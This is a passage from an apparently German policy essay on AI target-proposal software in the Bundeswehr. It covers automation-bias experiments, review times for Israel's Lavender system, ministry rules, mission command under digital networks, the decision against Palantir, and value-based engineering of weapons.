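*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* comes closer to a real strike. In the first of its two experiments, 135 students decided whether a simulated drone should attack each of twelve destinations, which held either violent enemies or civilian allies. For each destination they saw eight grey images, each for 0.65 seconds, and received unreliable AI advice. About five seconds of images gives a person little independent information to weigh against a confident recommendation.

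### Advice on how many civilians to risk

A target proposal can also include a moral judgment, such as how much damage to a farmhouse is acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied this kind of advice with 62 American military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command post with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

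The cadets then faced an invented war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million total deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with four million. After their first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to keep total deaths as low as possible. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their decision, and the proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 who had changed their decision, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their first choice.

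Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered again without advice, so some of this movement may have come from asking the cadets the same question three times. The sample is also small, and a dilemma involving millions of deaths is far from a lieutenant's work. But the cadets had known their assistant for months, which is rare in such research, and a single written recommendation was often enough to change how they weighed lives. Tossell and colleagues conclude that systems should present competing values at the same time. For the strike on the howitzer, the officer should see the case for attacking alongside the danger to the farmhouse before the system recommends an option.

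None of these experiments tested how officers handle the fluent, reasoned advice of a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests only what language models propose in military planning and targeting. Kahn and colleagues' participants read a short recommendation labelled "AI", with no supporting arguments. A program that gives plausible reasons for attacking the wrong vehicle might be more persuasive, or its reasons might give an officer something to check. Armies should find out which before they rely on a human reviewer to catch its mistakes.

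### What is known about Israeli review times

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of software proposing targets in large numbers. The Israeli army used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. The time officers spent on each recommendation is disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had spent about twenty seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The army replied that its analysts had to examine targets independently.

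Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post article and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the army's records of individual reviews.

Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation is not much more reassuring. If commanders accept a low level of confidence, even a reviewer with plenty of time and no automation bias may approve a doubtful case because it satisfies the rule. The commanders have then made the error in advance for every case, and they are responsible for it.

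The pace of American targeting is also a reason for concern. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, twenty people in an American corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. These figures show that armies buy such software partly to do the work with fewer people, so they will have time for review only if they plan for it. The figures do not measure how carefully anyone checked a target.

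### The same reviewer at twice the pace

Suppose, for illustration, that a program sends an officer 100 proposals an hour, of which 10 are wrong, and the officer catches half of the wrong ones. The officer has 36 seconds for each proposal and approves five wrong ones an hour. Headquarters then doubles the pace, which leaves 18 seconds for each proposal.

| Illustrative case | Time per proposal | Wrong proposals per hour | Caught | Approved by mistake |
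|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals an hour, half of the errors caught | 36 seconds | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 an hour, still half caught | 18 seconds | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 an hour, only a quarter caught | 18 seconds | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Even if the officer stays just as alert, mistaken approvals double. If the shorter time halves the share of errors the officer catches, mistaken approvals triple, from 40 to 120 in an eight-hour shift. The headquarters could still report that a human had approved every target.

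How much a second officer would help depends on what that officer can see. If two officers check every proposal and each independently catches half of the errors, only a quarter of the errors get through. But if both look at the same cropped image with the same label, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second check adds little. More staff can also allow more time for each check. If a proper check takes three minutes, 100 proposals an hour keep five officers fully occupied.

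Improving the program may seem better than improving the review. Suppose 10 in 100 proposals are wrong and the officer catches five of them, and engineers then reduce the wrong proposals to two. People tend to check reliable machines less carefully, as Lyell and Coiera found in a 2016 review of research that Kahn and colleagues quote. But even if the officer catches neither error, two wrong proposals get through instead of five. An army should not refuse that gain just to keep its officers attentive.

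But the officer's approval then contributes nothing. The engineers and testers have made the strikes safer, and they should answer for the remaining errors more than the officer does. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the enemy learns to make the program classify ambulances as launchers, the error rate could rise from 2 to 30 per cent overnight, and an officer who has stopped checking will not notice.

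The example leaves out correct proposals that the officer wrongly rejects. If a howitzer survives because the officer distrusted the program's output, it may kill German soldiers an hour later. Shorter reviews can increase both kinds of mistake, so the case for giving officers time does not depend on preferring caution to attack.

### What the ministry requires of staff

In K-9000/102, the BMVg lists excessive trust in AI, the shifting of responsibility to machines and the loss of skills among the risks. It requires staff to be able to check whether proposals are plausible, recognise faulty ones and act accordingly. People who use AI for a particular task must also be able to assess and interpret its results critically.

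These rules address competence, but a plausibility check is a weak test. Kahn and colleagues point out that today's AI errors are often plausible. If the program labels a harvester as a howitzer in a wood where the enemy is known to hide howitzers, the label is plausible, and the officer will find the mistake only by looking at something other than the proposal. The BMVg wants results to be understandable and, if necessary, open to detailed checking, with more explanation where the risk is higher. That lets officers trace what the program did, but it does not guarantee them a second source.

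Everyone with access to the Bundeswehr's computer network is to receive basic AI training, which the ministry wants to deliver with little time and effort, for example online. People who regularly use AI in decisions receive more, including material on the technology's limits, bias and the law of war. Weapon crews also train on their own systems. This division is reasonable for an organisation in which most people use AI for office work. However, Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest a danger in stopping at the basic course, since participants with a middling background relied on AI the most.

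The ministry makes practice without AI compulsory in critical areas. It reasons that people lose skills through constant or wrong use of AI and then lack them when the system fails, for instance because the enemy has disrupted it. It also wants the forces to develop and train alternative procedures for such failures. Practice without AI is probably the ministry's most useful measure for judgment, because someone who can still find a howitzer in raw video is better able to notice when the program has mistaken a harvester for one.

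Practice alone may not remove errors that people have already learned from a machine. In experiments on classification tasks, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes when they later worked without it, and in one experiment their errors did not decline at all during that later work. Soldiers should therefore learn to identify targets before they work with the program, and instructors should tell them the right answers when they practise without it. The ministry specifies neither this order nor how often soldiers should practise without the program.

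Another BMVg rule would help with independent thinking, but it was written for staff and administrative work. The ministry wants staff to use language models mainly for quality control and reflection, not merely to work faster, and the steps by which people reach their own judgment must always remain visible. A clerk who drafts a report must therefore record their own thinking, but the rule does not expressly require this of an officer who approves a strike. The officer could record what the video shows before seeing the program's label, which would restore the order of the aircraft experiments, in which people judged first. This would take time, however, and nobody can do it seriously 200 times an hour.

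### Who can say no

The ministry expects the most from leaders. Other staff learn to use AI correctly, while leaders should learn to permit it, limit it and answer for that choice. Their training is to cover the legal and ethical grounds for approving, stopping or extending the use of a system. It should also prepare them for conflict, so that they can enforce a decision to use AI or not.

This fits Innere Führung well, because it treats refusing a technology as part of leadership rather than a failure to keep up. But a battalion commander can use the same training either to switch off a ranking program that keeps producing errors or to impose it on a sceptical staff. The commander also has to justify restraint, because the ministry's risk management must count the dangers of not using AI, including inferiority to the enemy. The ministry is right to count them, but a commander who switches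 a program off because of a vague suspicion will find it hard to weigh that suspicion against a measurable loss of speed.

Officers and operators who review individual proposals get less support. The law lets them reject a program's recommendation, but a superior may ask why forty targets are still awaiting review. The public version of K-9000/102 has no rule protecting reviewers who reject many proposals or ask for more time.

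Saying no may also be harder for soldiers than for civilians. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* used brain imaging to compare officer cadets with civilians. The cadets had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own acts, when they disobeyed orders, even for another person's benefit. The study concerned orders from a person and measured agency indirectly, so it is only weak evidence about software. It is most relevant where a commander has told the staff to follow the program's ranking, because rejecting a proposal then comes close to disobeying a superior.

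### Screens, planted errors and limits on pace

Screen design can help or harm the officer's judgment. The BMVg states that AI systems must not influence decisions through manipulative formats or suggestive wording, and that training should prevent harmful habituation to their proposals. Applied strictly, this would rule out a screen that enlarges the "approve" button or hides the video behind two menus. The BMVg's position does not require designers to show the officer evidence against a proposal.

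According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people think critically about a recommendation and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A box reading "howitzer, 94 per cent, because of barrel shape" may therefore help less than a button that opens the original video. The evidence from West Point suggests that officers can learn to resist bad advice, though it does not identify what taught them.

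The Bundeswehr could measure whether its own reviewers catch a targeting program's errors. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In exercises, a headquarters could similarly plant false targets among the program's proposals, record how many the officers catch at different speeds, and set the pace of review accordingly. The ministry already requires figures on each AI system's accuracy and error rates, but not on how many of its errors the responsible people find.

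Without such a figure, nobody knows how much time a review needs, and the public concept sets neither a minimum time nor a maximum number of proposals per officer. Of the conditions for judgment, the ministry has thus done least to secure time. Its training rules improve competence, its rules on leaders give commanders some freedom to refuse, and its rules on traceability could give officers better information, but all three lose most of their value when an officer has only eighteen seconds per target.

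A headquarters under attack will sometimes have no time to review proposed targets properly. It should then stop counting its approvals as human judgment and plan the operation as if the software were choosing the targets. The commander would have to set the same limits in advance as for a weapon with autonomous functions, although the ministry does not require this for programs that only propose targets.

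## Mission command and central control in digital command systems

How well an officer can judge a proposed target depends partly on the officer's position in the chain of command. Fifty proposed targets can overwhelm a brigade headquarters, but divided among ten companies they come to five each, and each company knows its own ground. German military tradition favours delegating such decisions through mission command, a practice that digital command systems can either support or end.

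### The parts of a mission

Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep an enemy force on the far side of a river until evening, so that a neighbouring brigade can withdraw. This is the superior's intent. The brigade gives a company the task of holding the only bridge until six o'clock and the means to do it: an engineer platoon, two anti-tank teams and ten loitering munitions. The company commander decides how to use them, and whether to defend the bridge or blow it up.

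At three o'clock the enemy starts building a pontoon bridge four kilometres upstream. If the company stays where it is, it will follow its orders but defeat their purpose. Under mission command, the company commander has a duty to deviate from them. She should ask for new orders if she can reach the brigade. Otherwise she should move on her own initiative, report as soon as possible and answer for the result. The Federal Administrative Court's Pfaff judgment allows for this, since the orders it says a soldier may disobey include those made obsolete by a change in circumstances.

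Mission command also requires the superior to explain the intent, match the means to the task and set only the conditions needed for coordination. He must accept that subordinates will sometimes choose solutions he would not have chosen, and that some of these will be wrong.

Under Innere Führung, mission command is the right way to lead citizens because it relies on their judgment. People can act in the spirit of an aim only if they understand it, and a superior who has to explain an aim exposes it to questions. Baudissin gave a further reason in 1954, in a passage Koch quotes in the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung. He wrote that highly technical battle requires people at very many lower levels to recognise and carry responsibility. Armies should therefore put people in situations that challenge their sense of responsibility and let them experience the consequences of what they do or fail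 to do. If he was right, an army that makes junior leaders' decisions for them in peacetime cannot expect them to decide well in war.

This freedom lets a company commander choose how to stop the enemy, but it does not extend to judging whether the war is lawful, which is a matter for conscience-guided obedience.

### Two predictions about shared data

Generals used to leave decisions to subordinates partly because they had no choice. A brigade commander who heard of a pontoon bridge two hours late could not direct the company's response. If drone video reaches headquarters within a second and software proposes the best weapon for every target, he can choose which munition hits which pontoon. The company commander then only carries out instructions, or has nothing to do because the brigade launches the munition by remote control.

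Some German proposals point in this direction, even when their supporters do not intend it. Bock and Schmarsow insist that the Bundeswehr must keep mission command, which they consider the concept best suited to operations across land, air, sea, cyberspace and space. But in the future they describe, AI prepares orders that set out who does what, when, where, how and for what purpose. A battle-management system, the software that displays positions and carries orders, then sends each participant a plan adapted to them. The leader's personal contribution would be the guidance he or she had given the AI beforehand.

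This is hard to reconcile with leadership that leaves the "how" to subordinates. The two could be compatible if the software only suggested three ways of stopping the crossing and the company commander was free to ignore them all. But a finished plan that has already reached every vehicle takes some effort to reject, especially for someone who had no part in drafting it.

The opposite prediction assumes that communications will be jammed. In its August 2019 position paper, *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Landstreitkräften*, the German army, the Heer, expected cyberattacks, electronic warfare and small drones to disrupt communications almost always in the critical phases of a battle. Information would become a scarce supply, like ammunition and fuel, and troops would have to pass on as much of it as possible during short periods of connection. Fixed headquarters would no longer be viable because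 the enemy would find them. Leaders at the front would often have a few seconds to make decisions that command posts used to prepare well in advance, and commanders in the rear could lead only by "extended mission command", a term the Heer did not define.

In the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung, Lieutenant Colonel Christoph Kriege of the defence ministry also considers decentralised networks possible, because a single attack could not paralyse them. He expects flatter decision structures. In his view, AI gives a company the current picture, the estimate of the enemy's intention and the control over many weapons that only a large staff used to have.

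The Heer wanted a battle-management system without central components to support independence. But it also wanted to examine whether AI could direct artillery by choosing targets and ammunition, moving the guns and sending other forces against enemy reconnaissance. A central headquarters could use such a program to run an entire battle.

The technology therefore does not determine which prediction comes true. Werner (2026) argues in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?* that a new technology greatly increases an army's effectiveness only when combined with suitable systems, operational concepts and organisation. He thinks the Bundeswehr has so far treated AI mainly as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts. If he is right, the Bundeswehr may never actually choose between central control and independent units, and the outcome will depend on how technicians happen to configure the software.

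### Bandwidth, access rights and release authority

Each prediction depends on conditions that an army can check.

| | For headquarters to direct every weapon | For small units to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | A working link to every sensor and weapon at the moment of decision | Short periods of contact to update the unit's own copy of the picture, and computers in the unit that keep working in between |
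| Access rights | Headquarters can see every unit's data and take over its weapons | The unit can see its neighbours' data and use drones that belong to others |
| Release authority | Headquarters approves each attack | The superior has delegated approval in advance, within limits, and the weapons accept the unit's commands |

Limited bandwidth seems to favour independent units, but AI complicates this because it can reduce the data that drones need to send. The German brigade in Lithuania took 350 drones to an exercise in June 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches Heer will schnell mehr Drohnen einsetzen* (2026). If each sent video at an assumed two megabits per second, the command post would have to receive 700 megabits per second over links that an enemy would try to jam. If onboard software analysed the video and sent only a label, a position and a time, 1,000 bits per second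 for each drone might be enough, or 0.35 megabits per second in total.

On-board AI thus makes central control much easier, but it also leaves the brigade commander with 350 streams of labels and no pictures to check them against. People tend to accept such labels too readily. The company at the river may have both the label and a soldier with binoculars who can check it.

Administrators set access rights long before a battle, and have good reason to be strict. If the enemy captures a vehicle whose computer holds the whole brigade's picture, he learns where everyone is. Bock and Schmarsow want a future system to give each role the information suited to its level, which would also spare a lieutenant many irrelevant reports. But the company commander at the bridge must know that the neighbouring brigade is withdrawing and how long it needs. If the system withholds this because it is meant for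 higher levels, she cannot tell when deviating from her orders serves the intent.

Who has the authority to approve an attack matters most when the link between company and brigade fails. If a company's loitering munitions need electronic approval from the brigade, jamming makes them useless, even when the company commander can see a target. If she can approve attacks herself, the brigade must have told her in advance which kinds of targets she may attack, where and until when.

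Higher headquarters has good reasons to keep some decisions. A brigade can see that two companies are about to fire their last munitions at the same tank, or that a vehicle one company thinks is the enemy's belongs to a neighbouring company. It may also reserve to itself decisions on attacks near a hospital, and mission command has always allowed such conditions. Central control is more dangerous when it becomes a habit. If headquarters directs everything in exercises because the links work, junior leaders will have to decide for themselves for the first time when the enemy jams those links.

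### What the brigade in Lithuania is receiving

Digitalisierung landbasierter Operationen (D-LBO, digitalisation of land-based operations) is the army's programme for digital radios and battle management, meant to connect vehicles, soldiers and command posts. In 2019 the army still had to define the programme's aims and priorities, and announced a separate paper to do so. It also claimed that the programme could not achieve its aims without AI and robots. In 2023 a more basic practical problem became public. New radios were arriving before the ministry had settled how to fit them into the army's vehicles.

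A brigade cannot direct a company in detail without such radios, but the company then also lacks the shared picture that is supposed to make its independence useful. According to cash's *Wer kann Palantir in Europa ersetzen?*, the Bundeswehr already uses SitaWare, made by the Danish company Systematic, which can produce such pictures. A shared picture can support either mission command or central control, depending on who may see it and act on it.

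*Fünf Unternehmen bewerben sich um geheimes Bundeswehr-KI-Projekt* (2025) reported in April that the Bundeswehr wanted Uranos KI to be a kind of digital command post that would receive analysed data from radars, drones, cameras, satellites and lasers in real time. Three arms companies and two drone start-ups had submitted proposals in a secret tender worth about 80 million euros. The Bundeswehr planned to test two rival solutions, choose one, and equip the brigade in Lithuania with it from 2026.

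The brigade's trials and exercises suggest that sensing is becoming more centralized. In October 2026 it was testing sensors that send information from the battlefield to remote analysts, according to Defence24's *Germans will track Russian radars. New tasks for the brigade in Lithuania*. At the June exercise, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the army, was impressed by how the command post directed the drones. But according to the Rhein-Zeitung, he also told reporters that the army must integrate unmanned systems "at all levels", which would include companies and platoons.

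The same exercise prepared the brigade for disrupted links. wallstreet-online's *Bundeswehr stellt sich dem Drohnenkampf* (2026) quotes the brigade's commander, Christoph Huber, on the need to train tank troops together with drones, drone defence and electronic warfare. The troops tried to build a protective screen of jamming and defensive fire above themselves and to break up the enemy's. If soldiers beneath such a screen do not coordinate their frequencies, it can also disrupt their own links, so a company may lose contact even when the enemy is not jamming it.

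A network can carry data to the rear without taking decisions away from the front. The brigade could test whether decisions have moved to the rear by switching off the network for six hours during an exercise and recording what each company can still see, which drones it can still use and which weapons it may still fire.

### The decision against Palantir

The best-known software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines many kinds of data and proposes responses. According to *Bundeswehr erkennt KI-Risiko*, a ZDF report by Buschhaus and Stenglin, it can register several hundred targets at once and select within seconds which to attack. NATO uses the system, and *cash* reports that European officials and industry representatives admit that no European product is as capable or as well proven.

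In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber and information forces, nevertheless ruled Palantir out for the time being. He said in wallstreet-online's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* that Palantir's own staff operate the software at NATO, and that he could not imagine giving industry employees access to Germany's national data. According to Business-Panorama's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen* (2026), Palantir told the newspaper Handelsblatt that customers can install and use its software without Palantir staff on site.

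Palantir's reply only partly answers Daum's objection. Even if no Palantir employee sits in a German command post, the Bundeswehr still has to know who can maintain the program from elsewhere, change it or withhold an update. As an example of such dependence, Buschhaus and Stenglin describe how, in the autumn of 2026, satellite reconnaissance that Ukraine obtained from a company owned by Elon Musk stopped working properly without warning. Ukraine could no longer intercept some Russian drones, and they hit its cities. Sauer told them that European governments agree they must never get into this position.

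The Bundeswehr's two universities describe the alternative in *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study that the defence ministry requested. They define AI sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, regulate, use and, if necessary, deactivate AI systems securely and under one's own control. They want the Bundeswehr to train and run AI on computers cut off from other networks and to depend less on individual suppliers.

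Such sovereignty protects the chain of command from outsiders, but it does not determine how much freedom subordinates have within it. A purely German system could let a general in Berlin direct every munition in Lithuania. The universities' more technical recommendations, for applications that run on devices close to the user and work reliably in completely isolated networks, would help small units more. Buyers should test a company's computer without its link to the brigade, as well as the brigade's computer without its link to the internet.

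The search has taken longer than the Bundeswehr first planned, if the reports describe the same purchase. In April, Business-Panorama named three candidates for software in the Bundeswehr's planned private cloud: Almato from Stuttgart, Orcrist from Berlin and Chapsvision from Paris. The Bundeswehr was to test their products in the summer and award a contract at the end of the year. By September it was surveying 30 offers for battlefield software, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and a complete system in mid-2028. An insider quoted by cash said that the handful of remaining options can do less than Palantir's product but should meet 80 per cent of the Bundeswehr's needs within a year. Helsing, a German software and drone company, has offered the brigade a first version of its own software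 within months. In December 2026 ZDF still described commissioning a German or European company as an intention.

The brigade in Lithuania is due to reach full readiness at the end of 2027, about half a year before the complete system is due. It will have to manage with partial solutions until the system arrives, and even afterwards it will fight within NATO, whose headquarters use Maven. Daum says Germany already uses the results. A German commander may therefore receive an order based on an analysis that German soldiers cannot inspect. According to cash, Freuding considers it unresolved how different platforms can work together smoothly, who trains the AI and how safe the data are. A commander who has to deviate from an order based on such an analysis needs at least to know its intent, which a NATO headquarters can explain in words without giving anyone access to its software.

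### The drone battalion of 2019 under two arrangements

The Heer opened its 2019 paper with a fictional battle. Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs's battalion is protecting an electrical substation, and enemy drone attacks are tying down more and more of her troops. The brigade sends a company from a "tactical UAS battalion", which is equipped with small unmanned aircraft. The company commander, Major Wolf, has four platoons with 5,000 drones each, some with a wingspan of more than a metre and others smaller than a tennis ball. The first platoon launches its drones from two empty industrial buildings. The drones form swarms that watch the ground, relay signals, jam, intercept enemy drones and attack.

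Fuchs and Wolf see the same picture, and Fuchs can use the swarms herself. She lays part of one swarm as a barrier and assigns others to protect her vehicles and the substation, while Wolf positions his remaining platoons. When enemy vehicles drive into the barrier, several hundred drones rise within seconds, destroy the vehicles' sensors and mark the vehicles for other weapons.

The network works without trouble in this story, although the Heer predicts almost constant disruption in the same paper. Suppose instead that the enemy jams the link between Fuchs and the brigade while Fuchs's scouts see a convoy of fleeing civilians turn on to the road where the barrier lies.

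If Fuchs holds the rights to the swarm, she can close the barrier's attack window for that road, provided the relay drones can still carry her signal over the short distance. If the signal doesn't get through, only the limits she set beforehand protect the convoy. She also knows why the brigade wants to hold the substation, so she can decide whether to replace the barrier with an anti-tank team.

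Now suppose the brigade keeps the rights. This may work better before the jamming starts. The brigade sees that the main attack is heading for a neighbouring battalion and moves half of the interceptors there, which Fuchs would hardly have done on her own. Once the link fails, the barrier continues with its last settings. Fuchs knows about the civilians but cannot stop the swarm, while the brigade, which could stop it, does not know about them. Engineers could make the swarm shut down whenever it loses the brigade's signal. This would save the convoy, but the enemy would soon discover that jamming opens the road.

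A sensible system would let the brigade move swarms while it has contact and pass control to Fuchs when contact breaks. She would need a current list of where the drones are and what they may attack, and both staffs would have to practise the handover. Fuchs should keep the right to stop an attack throughout, because her troops are closest to the people a mistake would kill.

Even then, Fuchs does not choose individual targets. The Heer says that a human can no longer assign weapons to single targets in such intense phases. Instead, the commander releases a set of weapons for a particular area and period, and AI distributes them within fractions of a second. She is free to decide the area, the period and the purpose of the swarms, which the ministry's 2026 terminology calls setting the mission frame.

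The Heer's story also has no platoon leader or sergeant who decides anything. A lieutenant colonel and a major command swarms to do what would once have taken hundreds of soldiers with their own junior leaders. Power moves down to the battalion from the brigade and up to it from every level below, so both predictions can be correct about the same army. Wolf's company would not meet Baudissin's demand for responsibility at very many lower levels, however independent its commander was.

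### Whether a machine can receive a mission

The Heer describes small drones that work for longer periods without remote control on *Teilaufträge* (partial tasks), such as reconnaissance, blocking an area and attacking specific targets. Because *Auftrag*, the German word for a task, is also the first part of *Auftragstaktik*, it is easy to assume that a swarm receives a mission much as a company does.

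A machine can take on most parts of a mission. Programmers can describe an aim and a task, and the commander can assign drones and ammunition. The software can have wide freedom in choosing routes and formations, and may use it better than a person would. Deviating from the task is harder, because a subordinate deviates in the full sense only when something happens that the superior did not foresee. If the ten loitering munitions have the task of blocking the bridge, engineers can program them to search for other crossings nearby. But munitions that then fly upstream are only carrying out a broader task, since people had already foreseen another crossing.

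The Heer hoped that AI would do well in command by treating military situations as games such as chess or poker. Planners must then simplify the leader's options and put them into rules, but the Heer required that this not remove any option that could decide the battle. Leaving the bridge would have been such an option, and a list drawn up that morning might not have included it. Bock and Schmarsow object that a fully automatic decision process with model solutions would be predictable.

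These are limits of particular programs, and better software may overcome them. A system that can interpret an aim stated in ordinary language might well notice the pontoon bridge and propose attacking it. Suppose it judges such situations as well as a good captain.

A captain who leaves her post has to explain her decision to the brigade, and she may lose her command if she was wrong. The brigade commander can give her an open task because she will answer for how she uses her freedom. The system cannot answer for its decisions, so if the munitions turned away from the bridge and hit refugees waiting at the pontoon, the commander who had allowed them to deviate would have to answer for an attack he neither ordered nor foresaw.

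Open permission to deviate does little harm where a mistake would lose only drones, as in choosing a new reconnaissance route. But commanders who approve attacks in advance need to foresee what will happen, and such permission would take that foresight away.

An army could therefore allow machines to deviate from their orders only by holding back. The munitions could break off, wait, or report that their task no longer makes sense, but they could not attack a new kind of target or leave their area. But at the river, they would keep circling over an empty bridge while the enemy crossed upstream, unless someone within radio range could redirect them. The company commander is more likely to be within range than the brigade, so she should have the authority to redirect them.

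## Writing Innere Führung into the design of machines

The company commander at the river can redirect munitions circling over an empty bridge only if engineers have built in a command for this and someone has authorized her to use it. Training cannot make up for a missing function, so some German researchers and officers want Innere Führung to shape weapons as well as soldiers. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023), a study for the Defense AI Observatory at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, shows how this might work.

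One way to write Innere Führung into the design of machines is value-based engineering, a method that turns stated values into testable system requirements. The engineers' association IEEE published it in September 2021 as the standard IEEE 7000, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. Engineers apply it to one system at a time, so an authority could certify a particular weapon under it but not the weapon's manufacturer.

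Hofstetter has a professional interest in the method. She co-founded and helps run the company 21strategies, and she is responsible for values in GhostPlay. That Bundeswehr-funded project develops AI for fast defence decisions and includes the observatory. The study is therefore a practitioner's proposal, not an independent test.

### What ten officers wanted

The study draws on interviews with ten Bundeswehr officers in 2022, a sample that Hofstetter and Verbovszky call non-representative. The guiding question was how a "morally good Smart Comrade" could emerge from AI in line with Innere Führung, so it presupposed that one could. All ten officers supported using AI and agreed that the military leader who uses it bears the responsibility. In return they wanted realistic training, standards for how often the AI may be wrong, and the freedom to decide whether to use it. One officer pointed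 out that even if an AI's decision led to fewer deaths, the relatives of the dead would have nobody to talk to about it.

The officers agreed much less about values. Hofstetter (2022) notes in *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt*, the earlier German version of the study, that their answers did not converge on the same terms, although answers often do after ten or twelve interviews. One general said that some people would call it ethical "when we win and they lose". Hofstetter and Verbovszky blame this on the lack of objective moral norms and of precise language about values. The ministry's regulation on Innere Führung, which lists aims, duties and virtues, would have been a firmer starting point than interviews.

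### From a tank to a list of requirements

Hofstetter and Verbovszky explain the method with an invented "Smart Gepard". The Gepard is a retired Bundeswehr air-defence tank with a crew of three, and AI would let the smart version operate with nobody on board.

The design team first decides what belongs to the system. If the tank relies on its own sensors, the team includes them in the analysis. If it receives targets from a network, the team must also examine who supplies the data. The team then describes the setting, which determines who is affected. A tank built only for demonstrations affects auditors, parliament and procurement offices, while one that fights in Ukraine affects soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.

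A "value lead", a specialist trained in ethics, next asks the people affected what matters to them and is supposed to withhold his or her own opinions. They consider the tank using three ethical theories. They use utilitarianism to examine its benefits and harms, and Kant's ethics of duty to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. With virtue ethics, they ask what the machine does to its users over time, for instance whether operators who fight from a distance become careless or start to find killing trivial. This last question is the closest to Innere Führung, which is largely about what kind of person a soldier should be.

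The value lead groups the answers under core values. For the officers, human dignity included mercy, the ability to discriminate and the protection of a tank's own crew. Dignity can therefore support opposite designs. Protecting the crew is a reason to take people out of the tank, but dignity is also a reason to let only a person authorise fire. The people consulted approve and rank the groups.

The team then turns the values into ethical value requirements, which must be concrete enough to test. If someone has asked that a human authorise fire, the Smart Gepard could display the probability that a target is a legitimate adversary, for example 98.9 per cent. It could also count down the seconds left in which firing would be useful, and provide a button that lets a person hand the engagement over to the AI.

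Finally, the team looks for anything that could prevent a requirement from being met, estimates how likely it is, and derives technical requirements from the most serious risks. For example, the countdown might be correct only for the data that developers used to build it, so they may have to test it on other data or publish the test set. The team must deal with threats to a core value such as dignity early and outside this ranking. Tables link each person's statement to a value, so a tester can trace every function back to the people who asked for it.

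The Smart Gepard's screen meets its requirement but is a poor basis for judgment. As described, it shows the officer no picture of the target, and the countdown puts the officer under pressure to act. Even if the probability is accurate, about 11 of every 1,000 targets with this score are not legitimate, and nothing on the screen helps the officer recognise them. Hofstetter and Verbovszky write that such requirements make the ethics of an AI measurable. Engineers can measure whether a countdown is correct, but they would also have to test officers, for example with false targets in exercises, to find out whether the officers judge the attacks.

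### Responsibility as a record of the decision

Hofstetter and Verbovszky trace dignity through to the design of a screen but do not do the same for responsibility, although the officers considered it central. One officer asked what operators can do to live up to their responsibility for a machine's actions. Another said that soldiers must be able to give reasons for what they did. Applied to these remarks, the same method could produce a logging requirement for the loitering munition over the wood.

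| Step | Result for the munition |
|---|---|
| Doctrine | Soldiers answer for what they do |
| Value in this setting | The officer can explain afterwards why the attack seemed justified |
| Ethical value requirement | After every attack, an investigator can establish who decided what, when and on what information |
| Risks | The munition destroys its own record on impact; the record contains only the software's label; someone alters it |
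| Technical requirements | Before launch, the command post stores the original images, the label and its score, the mission limits, the software version and its settings, and the name of the person who approved the attack; the munition reports any change of target while it has a link; nobody can overwrite an entry |
| Test | Investigators who were not present reconstruct twenty exercise attacks from the records alone |

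If the munition loses its link and attacks a vehicle two kilometres away, the record will still show which software and settings the crew launched it with, though not what it detected at the end. Engineers can run that version in a simulator and discover the hidden search setting, and the officer can prove that nobody had mentioned it. The record therefore protects soldiers from unfair blame as well as exposing their mistakes.

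The log could also be misused. If it records how long each officer looked at each target, a superior can use it to pressure the slowest. The requirement should therefore include a rule on who may read the log. The method allows organisational rules of this kind.

### The ethics forum for the Future Combat Air System

Germany has also tried to bring ethics into the design of a real weapon. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a roughly 100-billion-euro project by Germany, France and Spain to develop a new fighter jet, drones to accompany it and a secure network, the "combat cloud", to link them. According to Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020), Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE created a panel of experts to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the system. The panel began work in Germany in 2019.

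The defence and foreign ministries took part in the panel, as did foundations, universities and think tanks. The panel's home page, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, lists the writer Nora Bossong, the theologian Ellen Ueberschär and Frank Sauer, who wants limits on autonomous weapons, alongside several Airbus managers. Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System* describes the members as "solely committed to their conscience". Still, both founders had a stake in the project, and the panel could only advise.

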